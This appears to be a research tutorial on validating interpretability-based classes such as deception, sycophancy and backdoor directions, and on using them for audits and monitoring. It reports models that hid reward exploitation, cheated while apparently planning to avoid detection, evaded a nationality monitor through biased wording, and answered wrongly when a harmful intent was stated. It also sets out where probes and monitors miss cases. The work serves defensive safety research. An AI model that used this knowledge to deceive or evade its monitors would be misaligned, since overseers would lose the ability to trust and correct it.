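Deceptive examples that look real are the hardest to find because real incidents are scarce, so the researcher will probably need tests that the model can't recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test environment whose transcripts none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real deployment data. For honest examples that look like tests, she can use ordinary requests rewritten as benchmark questions, as well as tests in which the model behaved honestly. She should use the same tasks in both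 settings where possible, so that subject matter doesn't become a new confound.

She should also check that the settings had the intended effect on the model, using at least two of the measures described above, because the model may represent a prompt as a test even when it looks realistic to her. After fitting the direction, she should measure how well it separates deceptive from honest examples within each setting, then repeat the measurement on a kind of test and a kind of real conversation that she left out of the fitting. If the direction separates them only in tests, her class covers only deception under test, and she can't assume that it applies in deployment.

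The same approach can separate evaluation awareness, meaning the model's representation that its current conversation is a test, from recognition that text is artificial or about testing. The examples should include a user designing a benchmark, a user editing a novel, and a plainly worded everyday request in a conversation that the system prompt describes as an evaluation. A measure of evaluation awareness should respond only to the third.

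If a model usually recognises tests, one of the four groups can be almost empty. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in its 180 unmodified runs, so they contain no examples of blackmail in a recognised test. Ablating the model's recognition of the test produces some blackmail, but the model then no longer sees the setting as a test, and the ablation changes the activations that the researcher wants to classify. She could instead script the missing behaviour, but a model may represent a script it reads differently from its own decisions. If neither method works well enough, she can compare deceptive with honest behaviour in settings that look real, then use honest behaviour in recognised tests to check that the direction doesn't respond to the test itself.

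## Checking that a class is what its name says

A "deception" direction that mainly tracks whether a conversation looks like a test has the wrong name. Psychologists have the same problem when they measure things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence. A maths test full of long word problems, for example, may partly measure reading ability. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for how well a measure captures the concept it is named after. Researchers can't establish it with a single number, so they collect several kinds of evidence, each of which could show that the name is wrong.

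High accuracy doesn't show that a class is what its name says, as an example adapted from *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) illustrates. Suppose one score is 1 for deceptive texts and 0 for honest ones. A second score is the same, except that it adds 0.5 whenever the text is about money, so deceptive texts score 1 or 1.5 and honest ones 0 or 0.5. Both scores rank every deceptive text above every honest one, but changing only a text's subject to or from money changes the second score.

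Four checks catch most naming errors. Doing them in this order makes sense because the early ones take less work and a class that fails them is rarely worth checking further.

| Check | Error it catches | Example for a "deception" class |
|---|---|---|
| Independent labellers agree | The definition is too vague to apply | Only one labeller counts bluffing in poker |
| The method finds nothing in meaningless data | The method produces classes from anything | A probe does almost as well on random labels |
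| The class separates from its neighbours | The name belongs to a related concept | The direction tracks disobedience |
| Intervening changes the expected behaviour and little else | The model doesn't use the state, or uses it for something else | Steering makes the model incoherent, not dishonest |

### Agreement between labellers

Suppose two people independently read the texts on which 200 latents are active and decide whether each latent is "safety-relevant":

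| | B: relevant | B: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: relevant | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| A: not relevant | 15 | 130 | 145 |
| Total | 55 | 145 | 200 |

They agree on 170 latents, or 85%. But both say "not relevant" most of the time, so they would often agree even if they labelled at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected if each person assigned labels at random in their own proportions. Both people call 27.5% of the latents relevant, so *p<sub>e</sub>* = 0.275² + 0.725² ≈ 0.60, and κ ≈ (0.85 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) ≈ 0.62. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

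The correction matters most for rare classes, and many safety classes are rare. If both people had chosen "relevant" for only 5 latents and "not relevant" for 165, with the same 15 disagreements each way, they would still have agreed on 85% of the latents, but kappa would have been only 0.17.

Kappa doesn't show why people disagree. If all 30 disagreements were latents that only A called relevant, kappa would be 0.63, almost the same as before. In that case A is probably using a broader definition, and one extra rule might resolve most of the disagreements. If each labeller called some latents relevant that the other didn't, they should read the disputed latents together and look for a kind of case that the definition doesn't cover.

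Agreement also doesn't show that the labels are right, because two labellers can make the same mistake, a particular risk when both are language models. Klein used two models to judge whether an edit to a text had changed only what it was supposed to change. Their agreement was only poor to moderate, so Klein kept only the edits that both accepted, which was 41% in one dataset and 93% in another. Klein also tested the judges against human labels and on planted errors. Someone labelling latents could do the same by mixing in a few latents whose correct labels are known.

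### Classes found in meaningless data

A flexible enough probe can learn almost any set of labels, including a meaningless one. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this effect in probes that read each word's part of speech from the internal states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn this only by memorising the tag for each word. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

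| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the large one can memorise meaningless labels almost as accurately as it predicts grammatical ones. Its accuracy on the real task is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar.

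*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. A probe based on prompting scored 74% on a control task, although the paper's other tests suggested that it was highly selective. The activations carry the identity of each word, which is all a probe needs to look up the word's random tag. A control score is therefore useful for comparing probes, but it doesn't cleanly separate the probe's contribution from the model's.

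A good control removes the concept but keeps the shortcuts a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written reasoning would help it answer directly. States from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position. For comparison, the paper trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes still beat the control probes, by 0.28 in AUROC on average for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. A researcher with a deception probe could shuffle the "deceptive" and "honest" labels within each test scenario in the same way. If the control probe does almost as well as the real probe, the real probe is mostly recognising scenarios.

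For a dictionary of latents, the equivalent control is an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained sparse autoencoders on the randomized models. Another language model described a sample of latents, then used each description to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the latent. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in small models.

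The latents themselves differed, however. Those from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens. A random network still gives each word its own pattern of activity, so a dictionary can find a latent for "river", and a language model can describe it correctly. In the trained models, but not the random ones, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. The finding is therefore a bigger problem for a class such as "mentions explosives" than for "the assistant is withholding something". A researcher can run the whole procedure on a random version of the model and count how many latents end up in the proposed class.

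Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model but made parts of the dictionary random. On activations from Gemma 2 2B, these restricted dictionaries nearly matched fully trained ones in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and in a test of editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). One baseline still had considerable room for learning, because each direction could move until its cosine similarity with its random starting point was 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. The result still shows that a good score on these tests isn't evidence that a dictionary contains the model's own concepts.

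They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of dictionary recovered only 7–9% of the directions, although they explained about 71% of the variance. Almost all the directions they found were among the most common, so these dictionaries may miss rare kinds of misbehaviour.

### Telling neighbours apart

Concepts that usually occur together are the easiest to confuse. Klein trained probes to detect whether a restaurant review praised the service, using data in which opinions of the food and the service matched 90% of the time. Klein then tested the probes on reviews edited to change only the opinion of the food. In Qwen2.5-7B, the edits moved the "service" score 54–83% of the way from one class to the other, even for probes statistically equivalent to the most accurate one.

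The training data caused most of this. In another experiment, Klein made negative product reviews more likely to use the first person, which has no natural link to sentiment, and the probes learned to rely on that too. When the data didn't link the two properties, the consistent shift mostly disappeared, though food edits still moved the scores of individual reviews. If balanced data isn't available, a researcher can choose between probes by testing them on examples where the two properties disagree, such as reviews of good service and bad food. Choosing probes this way reduced the unwanted sensitivity wherever it had been substantial, with little loss of accuracy.

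Harmfulness and refusal usually occur together, because models normally refuse requests they recognise as harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by studying cases in which a model accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. The study measured activations in three open models at two points, the last token of the user's request and the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. At the first point, harmful requests that the model went on to accept resembled other harmful requests. At the second, they resembled accepted requests. Harmless requests that the model refused resembled other harmless requests at the first point and refused requests at the second.

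Steering Llama 3 along the harmfulness direction made it refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and steering along the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. A researcher who ran only this test could have given both directions the same name. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which the two directions should produce opposite answers if their names are right. They described a harmless request and asked the model to answer "Certainly" if it could cause harm and "No" if it could not. Steering towards harmfulness changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering towards refusal generally left it at "No".

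This experiment is stronger evidence than the low cosine similarity between the directions (about 0.1 in Llama 2), because the researchers measured those directions at different tokens, where the model might store the same information differently. Researchers often calculate a "harmfulness" direction at the final token, where it mostly tracks refusal, so a monitor built on it could miss jailbreaks that work by suppressing refusal. In some of these jailbreaks, the model still represented the request as harmful at the earlier token.

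### One name, several behaviours

"Sycophancy" covers at least two behaviors, agreeing with a user who is wrong and flattering the user. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compares both with agreeing with a user who is right. For example, if a user says that 18 − 12 is 5, it is sycophantic agreement for the model to agree when it gives the right answer to a neutral version of the question. Calling the user brilliant counts as praise, whatever answer the model gives.

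In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07, so the model represented the two kinds of agreement differently even though they can look the same in its output. The direction for praise was nearly at right angles to both throughout. Steering towards sycophantic agreement changed its rate by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, while the larger of the changes in the other two behaviours averaged 1.0 point.

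Other researchers had successfully steered "sycophancy" as a single behaviour, which is consistent with agreement and praise having separate directions. Suppose agreement lies along (1, 0) and praise along (0, 1). A dataset that mixes the two produces a direction such as (0.5, 0.5), and adding it increases both. A developer who subtracts this direction can't reduce praise alone, and a test that measures only agreement would miss the change in praise.

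How far a class divides can depend on the model. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated giving in on a fact from giving in on an opinion. They trained a probe on one kind and tested it on both:

| Model | Trained on facts, tested on facts | Trained on facts, tested on opinions | Trained on opinions, tested on opinions | Trained on opinions, tested on facts |
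|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The figures are AUROCs. The steering vectors for the two kinds had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama, so one class may be enough for Gemma but not for Llama.

Whether to split the class also depends on its use. A probe trained on both kinds together scored 0.92 on each in Llama, so a monitor doesn't need the split. But splitting helped with steering, where separate vectors cut Llama's rate of giving in on opinions to 7%, compared with 14% for a combined vector, with the same limit on unclear responses.

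### Truth as a spectrum

Separating classes successfully can make the boundaries between them look sharper than they are. Ying and colleagues looked for both general and specific truth directions in Llama 3.3 70B. They trained a probe on all their kinds of truth together, removed its direction from the activations, and trained another on what remained. The first five directions found this way all worked well across all the kinds of truth.

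Ying and colleagues then removed four of these general directions and trained a separate probe for each kind of truth. Each probe was still accurate on its own kind but close to chance on the others. Other directions worked on only some kinds. They therefore describe truthfulness as a spectrum that includes both general and specific directions.

A catalogue with separate classes for "factual truth" and "ethical truth" would describe the specific directions correctly but hide what they have in common. A single "truth" class would hide their differences. A more informative catalogue would list, for each direction, the kinds of statement on which it worked and those on which it failed. These lists would need updating after the model was trained further. In the base version of Llama 70B, probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.62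 in the chat version.

### Interventions that can mislead

A class can pass the first three checks even if the model never uses the state. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found little overlap between the components that produce a probe's score and those that drive the text a model writes. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between how far apart the positive and negative examples were and how well steering worked.

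Intervening on the direction is therefore essential, but a successful intervention can still mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how an intervention can succeed along a direction the model doesn't normally use. Suppose a layer's activation is (2, 0) for harmful requests and (−2, 0) for harmless ones. Later layers ignore the first number. The second is always 0 in practice, but raising it would make the model more likely to refuse.

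Now suppose a researcher tests the direction (0.71, 0.71), which mixes the two. The projection is about 1.4 for a harmful request and −1.4 for a harmless one. She takes a harmless request and replaces its projection with the one from a harmful request, which adds (2, 2) to the activation:

$$(-2,\,0) + (2,\,2) = (0,\,2)$$

The second number is now 2, and the model becomes more likely to refuse. But if she copies the whole activation from the harmful request, she gets (2, 0). The second number is still 0, so the model's behavior doesn't change. The two requests differ along her direction because of the first number, and the direction affects refusal because of the second, but this layer never links the two numbers in normal use. The first result is therefore misleading evidence that she has found the model's representation of harmfulness.

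Copying the whole activation is therefore a useful comparison. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If copying one part changes a score by 12 and copying the whole changes it by 4, the rest must change it by about −8. They studied directions trained to change the output as much as possible. In one small Qwen model, copying the best such direction just before the output had three times the effect of copying the whole activation. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the effect of the whole, so a larger effect is not evidence of a better class. The comparison is worth making whether or not unused pathways explain the cases that Makelov and colleagues studied, which researchers still dispute.

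Ablation tests whether the model relies on a direction in ordinary use. In the toy example, steering along (0, 1) would cause refusals, but ablating it would change nothing because the activations have no component there, which would show that the layer doesn't normally use this direction. Ablation would not expose the mixed direction. Removing the mixed direction from (2, 0) leaves (1, −1), which makes refusal less likely, as one would expect if the direction really represented harmfulness. Ablation can also miss a direction the model uses, because a backup component may take over.

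Matched random directions help rule out general disruption as the only cause of an effect. The researcher should repeat the experiment with many random vectors of the same length at the same layer. Suppose steering towards "refusal" raises the refusal rate by 30 points. If the best of 100 random vectors raises it by 9, the effect is probably specific to the direction, but if 20 of them raise it by 30 or more, it isn't. For ablation, the random directions should carry about as much of the activations' variance as the real one, because removing directions with little variance changes almost nothing.

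The researcher should write down which behaviours she expects to change before running the test. Strong steering towards anger, for example, made Claude blackmail less often because it exposed the secret instead. She also needs a rule for judging side effects. Vennemeyer and colleagues counted a layer as selective if the intended behaviour changed by at least three percentage points and by at least three times as much as any other behaviour they measured. By this rule, steering towards sycophantic agreement was selective in 54% of Qwen3-30B's layers. The rule can't detect side effects on behaviours nobody measured. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), steering one concept affected others even though their probes appeared independent, so independent-looking probes don't rule out such effects.

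### Names that nobody compared

A class that passes all four checks may still have the wrong name if the researcher's comparison left out a better one. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* that directions named "correctness" or "safety" instead track the probability the model assigns to an answer, summed over all the ways of expressing it. On ordinary questions, the correct answer is often also the most probable one. A "correctness" direction that tracks probability could therefore satisfy labellers, fail on shuffled labels as it should, differ from the direction for politeness and produce more correct answers when used for steering.

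To separate truth from probability, Yu and colleagues trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, with the more probable one as the positive example. These probes still tended to pick out correct answers on new questions. In a small Gemma model, a steering vector built to favour correct answers instead favoured whichever answer was already more probable. The steering result comes from one model and questions with fixed options, so it doesn't show that every truth direction tracks probability, but it is a good reason to include the model's own confidence among the neighbours in the third check. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their truth probes might similarly track how coherent or likely a statement is.

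There is no complete list of neighbours to test, so Klein describes passing such tests as necessary evidence of construct validity, but not proof. The checks also don't show that a class is complete. A direction for giving in on facts could pass all four checks in Llama 3.1 8B, but a monitor using it would still miss many cases of giving in on opinions.

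## Validating a taxonomy for a particular safety decision

A class of representations can be accurately named and still be a poor basis for a particular safety decision. Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that simple probes can catch models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, built a direction from the same six questions as those probes and steered 16 backdoored models along it to disable the backdoors. It worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who has just downloaded a suspicious model doesn't know the trigger needed to build it. The same kind of direction may therefore be good enough to detect backdoors but useless for disabling them.

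Whether a class is good enough also depends on the consequences of its errors. Suppose a direction for "the user is lying" passes the four checks on its name but wrongly flags one honest user in 50. An auditor who uses it to choose which transcripts to read loses some time on false leads, while a developer who uses it to automatically refuse requests turns those honest users away. Anyone validating a class should therefore first write down the decision it will inform and the consequences of each kind of error.

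### Auditing: what the search would miss

In an audit, a missed problem is more dangerous than a false alarm, so the most useful evidence is how often auditors find defects that someone else planted.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this using AI agents as auditors. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of these preferences and hide that it was doing so. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded if its report established that the target knew its odd habits exploited errors in the scoring.

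According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors without access to the target model's training data succeeded 12–15% of the time when they could read text descriptions of its activations. Without the descriptions, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. This is a large improvement, but at least 85% of the investigations that used the descriptions still failed.

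A clean audit at that success rate provides little reassurance. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden motive of this kind. If an audit finds such a motive 15% of the time when it exists, and never reports one that isn't there, a clean result lowers the chance only to 8.6%. Ten clean audits would lower it to about 2% if each had an independent chance of success, but it would stay close to 8.6% if they all tended to miss the same motives.

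The choice of layer can create such a blind spot. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produced descriptions from a layer two thirds of the way through the target model, the descriptions mentioned its individual habits but not its motive of exploiting the scoring. Descriptions from just before the midpoint revealed the motive, but they mainly helped the auditors connect the habits to it and didn't significantly increase the number of habits found.

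The grading may have favoured internal tools somewhat. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a rubric that the researchers had extended to credit evidence from the model's internals. They adjusted the grading until it matched their own judgements of 22 reports, so those reports aren't an independent test of the grader. The credit for internal evidence can't explain the whole result, though, because auditors with sparse autoencoders could also present such evidence and did not reliably benefit.

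Auditors that could search only the pretraining documents often typed in "reward model" and found the fake study almost immediately, and the descriptions gave them no further advantage. Auditors that could search all the training data did worse because they mostly looked at data from the later stages. An audit report should therefore compare an internal tool with the best alternative available to the auditor, which may be an ordinary text search.

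Neurons can help with audits too. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original model. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models with backdoors and in models that became broadly misaligned after narrow training. The comparison requires a copy of the original model, which a developer normally has but an outside auditor may not.

Researchers used neurons to study "unlearning", which is training intended to remove hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested on cybersecurity knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. If a developer decides to release a model because it can no longer answer dangerous questions, a class that tracks whether the model answers is a poor basis for the decision, because the developer needs evidence about whether someone could still recover the knowledge.

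Finding one kind of defect doesn't guarantee finding another. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, describes pre-deployment audits that caught overt saboteurs but needed people to read the transcripts. Automated agents working alone missed subtle sabotage. The planted defects should therefore resemble the ones that would stop a release, and some should be hard to find.

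### Monitoring: how many alerts are right

A monitor has to find rare problems among conversations that are nearly all harmless. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor detects 95% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. A million conversations contain 100 bad ones, of which it flags 95. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. The share of alerts that are right is

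$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.94\%$$

Here π is the share of conversations that are bad, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. On a test set with 1,000 bad and 1,000 harmless conversations, the same monitor would raise 950 true alerts and 10 false ones, so 99% of its alerts would be right. Researchers often test on balanced sets like this, but the result gives almost no information about the workload in real use.

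For half its alerts to be right, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless conversation in 10,500. If a monitor raises no false alarms in *n* harmless conversations, one can be 95% confident that its true false-alarm rate is below about 3/*n*. Having no false alarms in 300 conversations therefore rules out only rates above 1%. Ruling out rates above one in 10,500 would take about 31,500 harmless conversations without a false alarm. These conversations should come from real traffic, and the developer should set the threshold before looking at them.

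The detection rate needs its own test. A monitor that catches all 20 known bad conversations in a test could still have a true detection rate as low as 86%. Because examples of serious misconduct are scarce, the detection rate will usually be the less certain of the two.

A probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the threshold a monitor needs. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.98, and its scores for bad and harmless conversations follow two bell curves of equal width. The probe catches about 72% of the bad conversations at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. If the developer raises the threshold to cut false alarms to 0.01%, it catches only about 21%. A developer choosing between monitors should compare their detection rates at a false-alarm rate that reviewers can handle.

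### What a second check changes

A developer can send each flagged conversation to a second check and alert a reviewer only if that check flags it too. The table assumes that the second check, like the first, detects 95% of bad conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and that its misses are unrelated to those of the first.

| When the reviewer gets an alert | Bad conversations caught, out of 100 | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
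|---|---|---|---|
| The first check flags it | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Both flag it, with independent false alarms | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Both flag it, but the second repeats 30% of the first's false alarms | 90 | 3,000 | 2.9% |
| Either flags it, with independent false alarms | Nearly 100 | 19,898 | 0.5% |

Adding an independent second check removes 99% of the false alerts but misses five more cases. Most of that benefit disappears if the two checks tend to make the same mistakes, even if each still has a 1% false-alarm rate overall. For example, two probes trained on the same transcripts might both respond to the formatting of a test. To check for this overlap, the developer should measure the second check's error rate on the first check's false alarms, not on ordinary conversations. An auditor, who worries more about missed cases, might prefer the rule in the last row for a small set of transcripts.

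A second check can also be much slower than the first. In the example, it processes only about 10,000 of the million conversations, so it could use almost 100 times as much computing power on each one without exceeding the first check's total. Mahadik and Skapars write that developers mostly use arrangements like this, in which a probe that needs little computing power triggers a classifier that needs more. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both deployed them by early 2026.

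The second check can work without reading activations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor in which Claude judges each conversation right after responding. The system adds a short instruction, and Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should look at it. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

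These percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so harmful conversations that the classifier missed don't count against the monitor. For example, since June 2026, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. Zhang and colleagues use self-assessment as an extra layer of defence. It is a reasonable check on users but a poor one on a model suspected of deception, because it relies on honest reports from that model.

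### Which detector to use

The classes in a taxonomy are not necessarily the best detectors. For instance, Shone and Dunlap's neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text. A 2024 post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, compared classifiers for detecting prompts about bioweapons. Those based on a dictionary's latents could compete with those based on raw activations, but they added complexity. The post suggests that raw activations may be preferable when accuracy matters more than the particular benefits of latents.

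A taxonomy is more useful when a new kind of misuse appears and nobody has labelled any examples. A monitoring team could select a few neurons or latents, use them to find cases, have people label those cases and train a probe on them. The team should also add cases found in other ways, or the probe may miss the same kinds of cases that the neurons or latents missed.

### Incident analysis: settling on the wrong cause

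Investigators already know that something went wrong, so their most serious error is to settle on the wrong cause. The developer may then fix the wrong thing and leave the fault in place. To support a claim about the cause, investigators need to study the checkpoint that misbehaved, ideally on the original transcript, and show that changing the suspected state changes the behaviour. They also need to test other obvious explanations.

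An early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, and one alternative explanation was that the word "vodka" in the message had suggested Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. They found the same pattern in Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish cases. They eventually found faulty training data, which was independent evidence because it didn't depend on the text descriptions being accurate.

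Claims about a model's reasons are harder to confirm than claims about what its transcript contains. When the model Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, descriptions of its activations indicated that it was thinking about how to avoid detection. If so, the incident was more serious than a careless shortcut. But Anthropic warns that such descriptions can be wrong, and a reader can't check a motive against the transcript the way they can check a detail about the text.

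Investigators can also find a spurious cause just by looking at many classes. Suppose they check 200 classes, each with a 1% chance of being unusually active in an ordinary conversation. If the classes are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one will stand out even if none was related to the incident. Investigators should run the same search on similar conversations in which the model behaved well, and test the remaining candidates by intervening on them.

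Lindsey gives clear public communication about causes as one reason for such investigations. A public incident report should distinguish three claims: that the model represented something, that the representation affected the model's behaviour, and that the model acted for that reason. Showing the second requires intervening on the representation, and showing the third also requires ruling out simpler explanations of the behaviour.

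### Deception: no reliable answer key

Measuring any of these error rates requires knowing which conversations are bad, and for deception, often nobody can tell. In November 2025, three Google DeepMind researchers argued in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the main obstacle to progress is a lack of examples that people can confidently label.

They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. They set aside flattery and similar problems because developers can measure these from behaviour and train them away, whereas a strategic deceiver might recognise such tests and behave well until they ended.

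Strategic deception can be hard to tell from reflex. An opossum that plays dead deceives predators by instinct, while a poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent believes. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play could be doing either. One test is whether the dog changes its behaviour when its owner is visibly sceptical. If it keeps whining in the same way, it has probably just learned that whining gets the door opened.

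It can be hard to tell whether a model planned to fool a monitor. In one study, DeepMind researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, with rewards that favoured applicants of certain nationalities. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, and the monitor did not detect this bias. The model may have planned to fool the monitor, or it may have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. The researchers consider the habit more likely because the training task was so narrow.

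The distinction matters for error rates because the two kinds of deception may have little in common inside the model. Suppose a test set contains 180 reflexive cases and 20 strategic ones. A detector built to find strategic deception could miss all 20 strategic cases and still score 90% by catching every reflexive one.

Role-play is a second source of doubtful labels. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a Secret Service agent who has to tell the president whether a secret facility is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, along with stage directions about its own posture and steady voice. MASK would count this as dishonest, but the model seems to have been writing fiction. When the researchers asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it often suggested an AI safety researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications.

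Prompts can also change what a model believes. The researchers told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model. It was very hard to make Gemini abandon this claim, whereas telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. The researchers concluded that the first prompt had changed the model's belief about its identity. If so, its claim to be Qwen was a mistake, and a detector would be right not to flag it, even though the test counted that as an error.

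The right label can also depend on how a model interprets its instructions. In one test, the user asks a multiple-choice question, says that the correct answer will help them build a bioweapon, and demands a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then wrote that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A wrong letter alone would look like a lie told to prevent harm, but revealing the plan to disrupt defeats the purpose of a lie. The wrong letter may have been a way to refuse while still following the instruction to give one letter.

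Researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test on Claude 3.5 Haiku with their own set of 129 two-choice questions. The model answered all of them correctly, but adding a statement of harmful intent to each question reduced its accuracy to 48.1%. The interaction between latents for harm and refusal turned the model's attention away from the correct answer. Steering against a single refusal latent restored accuracy to 93%.

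This preliminary result looks more like an automatic response than a deliberate strategy. A model that deliberately chose the wrong answer every time would score close to zero, whereas 48.1% is about what guessing would produce. But a model that deliberately lied on about half the questions would get the same score, so the score alone can't rule out deliberate lying.

### Workarounds and their limits

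The DeepMind researchers considered five ways around these problems. They think all five are worth pursuing but that none is enough alone.

| Workaround | Advantage | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Detect statements the model believes to be false, whatever its intent | Examples are easier to produce | Someone still has to establish what the model believes, and whether fiction counts |
| Take labels from the model's written reasoning | A written plan to deceive is usually clear evidence | Unwritten deception gets the label "honest" |
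| Train models to hold a known belief or to lie | Researchers can produce cases on demand | The model may learn a reflex, or not acquire the belief |
| Study misbehaviour in realistic tasks | Actions can reveal beliefs that words hide | There are more possible explanations for each case |
| Train on simple cases and hope the detector generalises | This often works in machine learning | Nobody has reliable strategic cases to test it on |

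Models trained to deceive often confess when asked whether they have just lied. Because a simple question catches them, detecting their lies is weak evidence that a method would work on a model that conceals its deception. Researchers can train the model not to confess, but then they can no longer confirm by asking that it holds the belief it is supposed to hide. One option is to plant a belief that affects other behaviour. For example, a model might never say that it believes the user is a woman, but still adapt its advice to that belief.

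Researchers have already used realistic tasks to build detectors for narrower behaviour. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies cheating for reward, and describes probes that use it to detect cheating as it happens. A developer can often check whether an agent cheated without determining what it believed. But an agent may cheat out of habit, so a probe that detects cheating well may still detect strategic deception poorly.

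A deception detector trained on simple lies might still work on strategic ones, but there is currently no good way to measure how often. Until there is, a taxonomy should name each such class after the behaviour in its examples, such as "misreports test results", and state that the detector's detection rate for strategic deception is unknown. An alert from such a detector can justify a closer look, but a decision to stop a deployment needs other evidence too.

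### What a published taxonomy should report

Readers need enough information to judge whether a taxonomy suits their own decision. The table lists what to report, with an invented example for a class called "misreports test results".

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The decision, what an alert triggers, and unsuitable uses | Sends coding sessions to a reviewer; unsuitable for automatic blocking or as proof of intent |
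| Models and checkpoints | The exact version, layer, direction and threshold | The release checkpoint at layer 40, with a threshold of 2.3; no fine-tuned versions tested |
| Contexts tested | Languages, lengths, roles and tasks, including failures and gaps | English sessions of up to 50,000 tokens; failed when a persona told the model to exaggerate; other languages not tested |
| Error rates | Counts as well as percentages, the source of the labels, and the expected share of alerts that are right | Caught 46 of 50 known cases (92%, with a 95% interval of 81–97%); 31 false alarms in 40,000 ordinary sessions; labels from test logs; about 37% of alerts right if one session in 2,000 contains a misreport |
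| Share left unclassified | Units without a class, and activity that the units don't capture | 38% of the latents active in these sessions have no class; the dictionary leaves out 25% of the variance |
| Events that require retesting | Changes that could alter the class, its threshold or the test itself | A new checkpoint, fine-tuning, new tools or system prompt, longer sessions, a different mix of users, training against the monitor, or an incident it missed |

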